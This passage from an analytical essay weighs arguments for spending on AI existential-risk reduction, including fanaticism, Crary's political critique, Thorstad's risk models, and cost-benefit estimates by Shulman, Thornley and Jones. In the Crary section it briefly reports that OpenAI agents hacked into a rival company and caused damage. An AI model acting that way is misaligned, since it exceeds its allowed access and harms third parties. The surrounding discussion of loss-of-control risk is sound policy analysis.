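Greaves and MacAskill ask us to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 1 million lives, a thousand times as much as the safe option. Anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. A theory is fanatical if it requires such gambles however small the chance of success, as long as the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

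An argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas creates a problem for the obvious remedy of ignoring very small probabilities. It starts with an option that saves 1,000 lives for certain. The next option multiplies the chance of success by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. This seems a clear improvement, and so does repeating the step. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success has fallen to one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble must be better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say that at some step even an enormous increase in the number of lives saved does not make up for a tiny fall in the probability, or else give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

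Neither way out is attractive, but a government may not need one. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People take precautions against smaller risks. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't think it fanatical to wear a helmet. But if the chance of preventing a catastrophe is proportional to the amount spent, a donor who gives $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of doing so, and few everyday precautions guard against risks that small.

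The argument from the size of the future can also depend on very small probabilities. The estimate of 10²⁴ people relies on scenarios that may be very unlikely, and Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is far smaller than any probability people normally act on. The argument is more convincing for a government that spends $1 billion on AI safety and expects only 10¹⁴ future people. It then depends mostly on whether the money would reduce the risk.

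### Crary's political criticism

The philosopher Alice Crary rejects judging actions by adding up welfare. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that we can't recognise injustices such as racism without knowing their history, and that an abstract measure of wellbeing hides them. She thinks the debate about neutrality is empty because it makes no sense to ask, in the abstract, whether more happy people would be a moral gain.

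Her main objection is political. She says longtermists make present suffering look unimportant and don't examine the economic system that made their donors rich. They rank climate change below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone, and she objects that it is already killing people and driving them from their homes. She also compares their reasoning to that of dictators who would sacrifice millions for a glorious future.

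Crary applied this criticism to AI companies in an April 2026 lecture, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She argued that longtermism makes building human-level AI look like philanthropy and lets companies play down harms such as biased algorithms, the exploitation of workers and heavy energy use. She noted that Elon Musk shared *Astronomical Waste* in 2022 and called it "likely the most important paper ever written". She also doubts that language models will become agents, meaning beings that can step back and ask what they ought to do. But the OpenAI agents that hacked into a rival company did damage whether or not they were agents in this sense.

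In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) answers the complaint about measurement. He sees no reason why we could roughly estimate the harm of human extinction but not the harm of racism. He says effective altruists should support political change if the evidence suggests it would do the most good, and that otherwise the critics have no grounds for preferring it. Crary would reply that people who rely on such estimates will fail to notice the relevant evidence. This is a fair warning about how people apply the method, but it doesn't show that people who use it must leave politics out. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be even stronger for institutions than for individuals, and *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* counts permanently unjust institutions among the existential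 risks.

Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view justifies atrocities. They say that some acts may be wrong almost regardless of the benefits, and that there is nearly always another way to do a similar amount of good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. A strict utilitarian can make only the second argument, which depends on the facts of each case.

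The charge about AI companies is partly about how people use the argument, and people can misuse an argument whether or not it is sound. Bostrom's original version gives little support to a company racing to build dangerous technology, since he thought reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He also warned in 2013 that people could exploit speculative fears of catastrophe to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk.

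## Whether a risk reduced now stays reduced

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 of AI safety work does as much good as saving 100 lives. This assumes that if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, all 10¹⁴ future people will exist. But humanity would still have to survive engineered pandemics, nuclear war and whatever people invent later. If one of these killed everyone in 2250, the AI work would have added a few generations instead of a million years. Thorstad has calculated how much difference this makes.

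### What one safer century is worth

*High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord. Every century has the same value, v, and in every century humanity has the same probability, r, of dying out. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century contributes (1 − r)v to the expected value of the future, the next contributes (1 − r)²v, and so on. The total is

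v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if it is 0.1%.

Suppose we halve the risk this century, from 20% to 10%, but it returns to 20% afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of the century, v, plus a future worth 4v. Halving the risk therefore raises the expected value from 0.8 × 5v = 4v to 0.9 × 5v = 4.5v, a gain of half the value of one century.

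If the risk had been 2%, surviving this century would have been worth 50v, and halving the risk would have raised the expected value from 0.98 × 50v = 49v to 0.99 × 50v = 49.5v, again a gain of 0.5v. In general, cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. The gain doesn't depend on r because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future in the same proportion.

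In this model, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for safety work, though people often argue for the work by pointing out how high the risk is. If the work can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk weakens the case. Removing one point from this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century and 0.05v when it is 20%. Even halving the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, only raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

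Later centuries may be better than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad lets the value of the Nth century grow in proportion to N, N² or N³. Growth in proportion to N³ fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The table gives the gain from halving this century's risk, in multiples of v.

| Value of the Nth century | 20% risk a century | 2% | 0.2% |
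| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N × v | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| N² × v | 22.5 | 2,475 | about 250,000 |
| N³ × v | about 300 | about 370,000 | about 370 million |

Growth helps most when the risk is already low, because a civilisation that faces a 20% risk every century rarely lasts long enough to benefit. Exponential growth is an exception, because if value rose by 25% a century forever, the expected total would be infinite even at a 20% risk. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially forever. If average income grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

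### A short time of perils and a long one

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a time of perils, when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level, s. A safe future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

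fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first term is the gain within the dangerous period, which can't exceed fv. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

Take a dangerous period of two centuries at 20%, followed by a lasting risk of 0.1%, so that S = 999v. Halving this century's risk adds 0.5 × 0.36v + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 80v. This is 160 times the gain without a safe period. (For a 10% cut in the same case, Thorstad's text gives 160v, but his formula and table give 16v.)

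If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a one-in-70,000 chance of surviving it. The second term shrinks to 0.002v, and halving this century's risk is again worth 0.5v. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should take every precaution, while the second should probably enjoy the time left.

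The lasting risk matters as much as the length of the dangerous period. If that period is two centuries and the lasting risk is 1%, the gain falls from 80v to 8v. When the period is short, pessimism about the risk no longer weakens the case for safety work. The factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when r = 1/N, so with two dangerous centuries, halving the risk is worth more the higher the risk is, up to about 50%.

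### Whether AI would end it

Many people who worry about AI expect the period of danger to be short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, it would take about 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually everything. A superintelligence that people could trust might then guard against the other dangers by watching for new pathogens, designing vaccines within days and stopping states from going to war. Bostrom has suggested that a single entity in control of civilisation could manage existential risks in this way.

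Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* and leaves it unanswered. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human intelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, the guardian may take longer to build, but a superintelligence that took a century to build could still protect humanity. A harder problem is that the guardian has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. At a risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would last about a thousand centuries on average. Several rival AIs might not provide this protection, and a single AI strong enough to provide it could also make a dictatorship permanent.

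Thorstad considers other ways the danger might end and finds none convincing. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. He notes that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so if the government of one of them started to care about everyone instead of its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. But risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% to 0.1%. Another possibility is that people will settle other planets. This would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth.

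Forecasters' answers offer weak evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median forecasts were 20% by 2100 and 40% within a thousand years, which implies a risk of about 3% a century after 2100. That is a large fall, but if the risk stayed at 3%, halving a 20% risk this century would add only about 3.3v. The risk after 2100 is probably lower than 3%, because the longer-term question also covered milder outcomes.

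### Growing out of danger

Economic growth might end the dangerous period without a guardian. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats the yearly chance of catastrophe as a hazard rate that depends on how advanced technology is. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, x, and the probability that humanity survives is e⁻ˣ.

Suppose humanity needs a century to get through a stage of technology with a hazard of 0.1% a year. This stage adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, X, and humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving it. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is about 95%. If technology stopped advancing at this stage and the hazard never fell, humanity would eventually die out, even though the hazard is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The hazard might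 be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Faster growth helps only if the hazard eventually falls, and in the model it falls because richer people will pay more to stay alive. As people's incomes rise, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more. The hazard rises at first, while people accept new dangers in return for growth, and falls later, when they spend enough on safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting only if doubling people's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by more than half, which fits several empirical estimates. It must also be possible to lower the hazard by spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

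In one simulation, the risk to humanity's survival is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists fear new technology. The 2024 model addresses this by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but it doesn't address his objection that countries underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner sets safety spending optimally, and accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered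 can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This seems a serious problem for AI, which both companies and countries are racing to develop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI's values become fixed before people notice the danger, the safety spending may never happen.

For AI, it also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new system carries a fixed chance of catastrophe when first built, building the same systems sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If building several at once is more dangerous than building them one after another, going faster can increase the total risk. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This conclusion is about technology as a whole, and they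 add that speeding up vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace.

Gan applies the same distinction to a pause in AI development. Merely slowing down leaves each advance as dangerous as before and gives existing systems more time to cause harm, so the extra time is useful only if people learn something from it. His scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's guess of a 75% chance of permanently losing control if development continues at full speed. A lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path up to a year late, could reduce this to 8% if the research is productive enough, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

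### Thorstad's three mistakes

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk also depends on what happens after this century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the cut must be in the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. A 10⁻⁸ cut in cumulative risk may therefore require cutting today's risk about 100,000-fold and keeping it there, which no single generation can do.

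The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything other than the danger one is working on. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to lower biological risk by 1%. On their highest estimates of the danger, the cost was between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad redoes the calculation, assuming that total existential risk is 20% a century and that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. The cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, while the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100. But if total risk is 1% a century, biosecurity costs at most $50 per year of life and is the better choice.

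The third concerns population. Longtermists often multiply the number of people a planet could support by the number of centuries it will stay habitable, but people may not choose to have that many children. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3, and in most rich countries the number has been too low to replace the population for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that, if this continues, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A war or famine that shrinks the population could then cost a substantial fraction of the lives that extinction would, a point Thorstad takes from Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*

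He makes a similar point about space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and $1 million spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same amount spent on health if the later risk is below 1.34% a century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next, the risk has to be below 0.145% a century.

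The population argument is weakest for AI. Birth rates are a poor guide to how many digital minds there would be, and Thorstad himself notes that people could program such minds to value expansion. He leaves readers to decide whether that would be welcome.

### Whether AI work still comes out ahead

Mathers asked in 2025 whether longtermists had an answer to Thorstad's criticisms, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. That December, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied directly to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes the blogger's main argument, which is that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸, and dividing that by 100 makes no difference. Thorstad answers that his critics keep assigning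 such probabilities without much new argument for them.

Thorstad is right that a probability of 0.01% needs to be justified, and anyone who relies on 10⁵² people also has to accept fanaticism. But a commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a more modest version of the reply, arguing that Thorstad doesn't take enough account of uncertainty about which model is correct. If there is a reasonable chance that surviving this century leads to lasting safety, that possibility can dominate the expected value even if the constant-risk model is more likely to be true.

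The example of the donor who can save a child for $3,000 shows how much this matters. Suppose again that $1 billion removes one-thousandth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The table shows how high that risk must be for the AI project to be the better choice.

| If humanity survives this century | Expected number of people at stake | Required AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people now alive count | 8.3 billion | 4% |
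| 30 billion more people are born | 30 billion | 1.1% |
| 10 billion people a century, 20% total risk every century | 50 billion | 0.7% |
| The same, with a 1% chance that later risk falls to 0.1% a century | 150 billion | 0.2% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of that fall | 1 trillion | 0.03% |
| 10¹⁴ people are certain to follow | 100 trillion | 0.0003% |

If the risk is 5%, the median in Grace's survey, Thorstad's corrections shrink AI work's advantage over the charity but don't remove it. With constant background risk, AI work still does about seven times as much good. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, either background risk or falling birth rates is enough to put the charity ahead. The experts' disagreement about the risk, which seemed irrelevant when 10¹⁴ people were at stake, now affects which option does more good.

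The distinction between cumulative and per-century risk doesn't change the ranking by itself. It undermines Bostrom's figure, but Greaves and MacAskill were already considering a reduction in this century's risk. Background risk and falling birth rates reduce the value of preventing extinction from AI, pandemics or asteroids by the same factor, so they don't change the order of the three in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison.

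The ranking can reverse again depending on the chance that AI would end the time of perils. At 10%, AI work beats the charity even on the AI sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12%. At 1%, it wins on the superforecasters' estimate but not on the sceptics'. At 0.1%, the risk needed for AI work to win is back to almost 0.6%, so the charity wins on both estimates.

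## The argument from the lives of people now alive

A government that cares only about its own living citizens can weigh the risk of AI catastrophe without the guesses about distant centuries that a longtermist has to make. A catastrophe in the next decade or two would kill citizens who are alive today, and governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on keeping them alive.

### What the United States should pay to protect Americans

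The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which in the United States is about $10 million. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists infer such amounts from what people pay for smoke alarms and airbags, and from the extra wages for dangerous jobs. American agencies use the result to decide whether a safety measure, such as a new road rule, is worth its cost.

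Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. At that rate, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

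Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of precautions costing less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so with 330 million Americans the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth more than the package costs.

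These are cautious choices. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

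The calculation also covers three dangers. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On their cautious figures, though, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If AI has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe this decade, the spending would have to remove only about a six-hundredth of that risk.

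### Why not use the longtermist argument?

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists against asking governments for far more than this. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a minuscule reduction in existential risk is worth an extreme sacrifice by people today. A government that accepted this might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Most voters don't care that much whether future generations exist, so a democratic government that adopted such a policy would soon lose their support.

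This is an argument about what governments can do, and longtermism could be true even if no electorate would vote for it. But Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would gain little from the more extreme policy anyway. The best ways to lower existential risk, including AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The remaining measures are less effective, partly because precautions overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would lower it by only another quarter of a point.

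The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody knows whether returns on AI safety diminish as steeply. Shulman and Thornley make an exception for projects such as refuges, which would save few people now alive but might let humanity recover. They think governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American would pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, but should otherwise commit to the cost-benefit policy, even in private and even after it has funded every project that passes the test.

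### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums, also without counting future generations. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

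That sum assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's model drops this assumption. It takes for granted that AI will arrive, and considers a typical person who has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk of extinction, x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV, where c + x = y.

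Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, and βV is the value of the rest of the person's life, discounted because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done as consumption. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, this condition becomes

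s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. The risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

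To get more exact answers, Jones has to specify how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, half of the 1% risk remains however much people spend, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, which brings the risk down to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would bring it down to 0.625%. The table gives the March 2025 draft's results for the best share of GDP to spend each year, with one assumption changed at a time.

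| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since most of these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. In 65.1% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33.1% it was best to spend nothing. In the final version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most cases. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for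 Stanford's business school, that is more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

It is best to spend nothing when even the first dollar does less good than it would as consumption. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP is what people would be willing to pay to remove all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's income. After ten years the typical person has 30 years left instead of 40, which with discounting reduces the value of life from 180 years' consumption to about 120. Half of the 1% risk is removable, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were five times less effective, ξ would be 0.1 and the left-hand side would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be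 zero.

### One year's cost and ten years' benefit

The baseline result can't be right on Jones's own assumptions. In slides from August 2025, Jones states that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 each. The reduction costs more than it is worth, yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of GDP in total.

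The factor T in the condition for spending nothing is a problem because Jones counts the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption removes T from the condition and lowers the left-hand side at baseline from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The model is still useful, because the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5% is therefore the right share for a risk of 5%, and the 15.8% for a risk of 1% is right for 10%, the figure that Hinton called not unreasonable for the next decade. If the risk is below about 2.4%, it is best to spend nothing. The simulations behind the 8.1% average include no risk above 2%, so the corrected share would be zero in most of them. It would be above zero in a few, where spending is more effective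 or lives are worth more. Jones ran another set with risks of up to 10%, and the correction would lower its average best share from 20.7% to less than 8.1%.

The rough product of three factors also still holds, but 1.8% is a share of one year's income. Spread over a decade, it is about 0.18% a year, or $56 billion. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones proposes spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, and describes this as easy to justify. His figure is much closer to 0.18% than to 8%. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't have this problem, because they add up ten years of costs before comparing them with the benefits.

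### Whether everyone's death is the sum of all deaths

Both calculations value a life at a price that comes from small risks to individuals. There is no market in which people buy protection against the end of humanity, so Jones multiplies the value of one life by the number of people who would die, as do Shulman and Thornley. Economists usually study recessions, floods and wars, after which output recovers, as a ministerial lecture on extinction from the Australian Treasury (2026) points out.

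These calculations probably leave out part of what people would pay to avoid extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a small personal risk might pay much more to avoid the same risk to their whole family. The calculations also leave out an AI takeover that people survive. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari gives the concentration of political power as an example of a catastrophe that need not end in death.

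Governments, however, act as if preventing extinction were worth much less than the lives it would save. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what the United States spends on deflecting asteroids. She puts the cost at a generous $3 billion and guesses that the programme halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, this saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at about $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would imply. Her risk estimate counts some disasters that would destroy only a city as if they killed everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids that might end civilisation raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million, still well below $7.5 million.

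Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may be poor at judging small probabilities. The second seems more likely, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not defend against asteroids. If so, the low spending is a mistake, not a reason to lower the value of a life. But it does suggest that voters won't press for spending 1% of GDP, particularly when the risk is as hard to judge as it is for AI. Growiec and Prettner find that a greater threat can also weaken the incentive to invest in avoiding it, because people who expect extinction have less reason to save for the future. In Jones's model, where the danger comes only once and survivors can expect to live out their lives, a greater risk instead calls for more spending.

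The comparison with Covid-19 is a weaker argument than the one based on the value of a statistical life. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up. People who stayed at home also mainly protected themselves and those close to them, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But Chevalier points out that safer AI would protect every country, including those that paid nothing. Other countries might therefore leave the spending to the United States, or develop AI faster while it held back. Cooperation could instead make more spending worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

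### Whether the money would do any good

Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces the risk from AI. In slides from July 2025, Jones set the effectiveness of spending at 0.1 instead of 0.01 and the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, and got the same 1.8%. Getting the same answer after changing both guesses tenfold is not evidence that the answer is right.

Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, so spending 1% of American GDP would be an increase of more than 3,000-fold. There may not be enough competent people to use that much money. A commenter on the October 2025 forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) fears that even $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter notes that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing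 it. These concerns are a good reason to increase budgets gradually and see what the first few billion dollars achieve, but they are a weaker objection to the $10 billion over a decade that Shulman and Thornley propose.

Some of the cost might be lost income rather than spending. Lashkari notes that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it develops. If companies released new systems more slowly, the country would give up income, as it did when people stayed at home in 2020, but nobody would have to find work for tens of thousands of new safety researchers. Jones mentions slowing down as one option, but the model keeps people's income fixed whatever they do about safety, so it can't be used to work out how much growth is worth giving up.

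### Compared with saving children

Another commenter on the same forum post objects that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. The gap is larger with GiveWell's lower figure of $3,000. This is a problem for using Jones's figure to guide donors who care equally about everyone alive, since they could fund bednets in Nigeria instead. The American government doesn't normally choose between its own citizens' safety and bednets abroad, so the objection doesn't count against its spending on safety.

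Shulman and Thornley's package is expensive by the donor's standard. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a disaster that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even if the reduction is 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. But the package is mostly biosecurity, and the AI part could be much more or much less cost-effective than the package as a whole.

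For AI work, the answer depends on what share of the risk the next $1 billion would remove. For a government that values the lives of its 340 million citizens at $10 million each, the money must save 100 of them to be worth spending. For the donor, it must save about 333,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people. The table shows what share of the risk the money has to remove in each case.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Share for the government | Share for the donor |
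| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0003% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 4% |

Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If they are right, the donor should choose AI work over the charity whenever the risk is above 0.4%. Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion would remove about 0.0012% of it. That would justify the spending for the government if the risk is 10%, but not if it is 1%. The donor should choose the charity whatever the risk, because AI work would cost about $10,000 per life saved even if extinction were otherwise certain.

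These two guesses differ by a factor of about 800, far more than most estimates of the risk differ from each other. This may be partly because Greaves and MacAskill are considering careful spending in a neglected field, while Jones is considering trillions of dollars. The first billion dollars could fund the best ideas, leaving little worth funding by the thousandth. Jones's formula barely allows for this. It makes the first billion only twice as effective as a billion spent on top of a full year's GDP, so it may be too pessimistic about small budgets.

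The donor also has to consider when the catastrophe would happen. Someone who counts only people now alive can't use a forecast for the whole century without adjusting it, because by 2090 most of those people will have died of other causes and the rest will be old. A child saved from malaria also has more years ahead than the average person AI might kill. Both points favor the charity, but they matter less if the catastrophe would come soon.

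Concern for people now alive can justify putting work to reduce AI risk ahead of the best charities, but only if the risk over the next few decades is fairly high and spending reduces it effectively. Each additional billion dollars would probably reduce the risk by less than the one before, so this work could be the best use of the first few billion dollars but do less good per dollar than bednets long before spending reached 1% of GDP.

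## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Delaying advanced AI would postpone the faster growth, new cures and perhaps much longer lives it would bring if it went well. Anyone deciding whether to delay it has to consider these benefits, although a donor choosing between AI safety work and bednets can ignore them. Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom have each tried to work out how large a risk of extinction the benefits could justify.

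### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when we should continue the rapid progress of AI and when we should stop. The working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a choice of how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g = 10% and carries a δ = 1% chance of killing everyone. Survivors then stay at the new level of consumption. If consumption starts at c₀ and u is the wellbeing it brings, expected wellbeing is proportional to

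e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. In the first year, the expected loss of life is worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should start using the AI. As they grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

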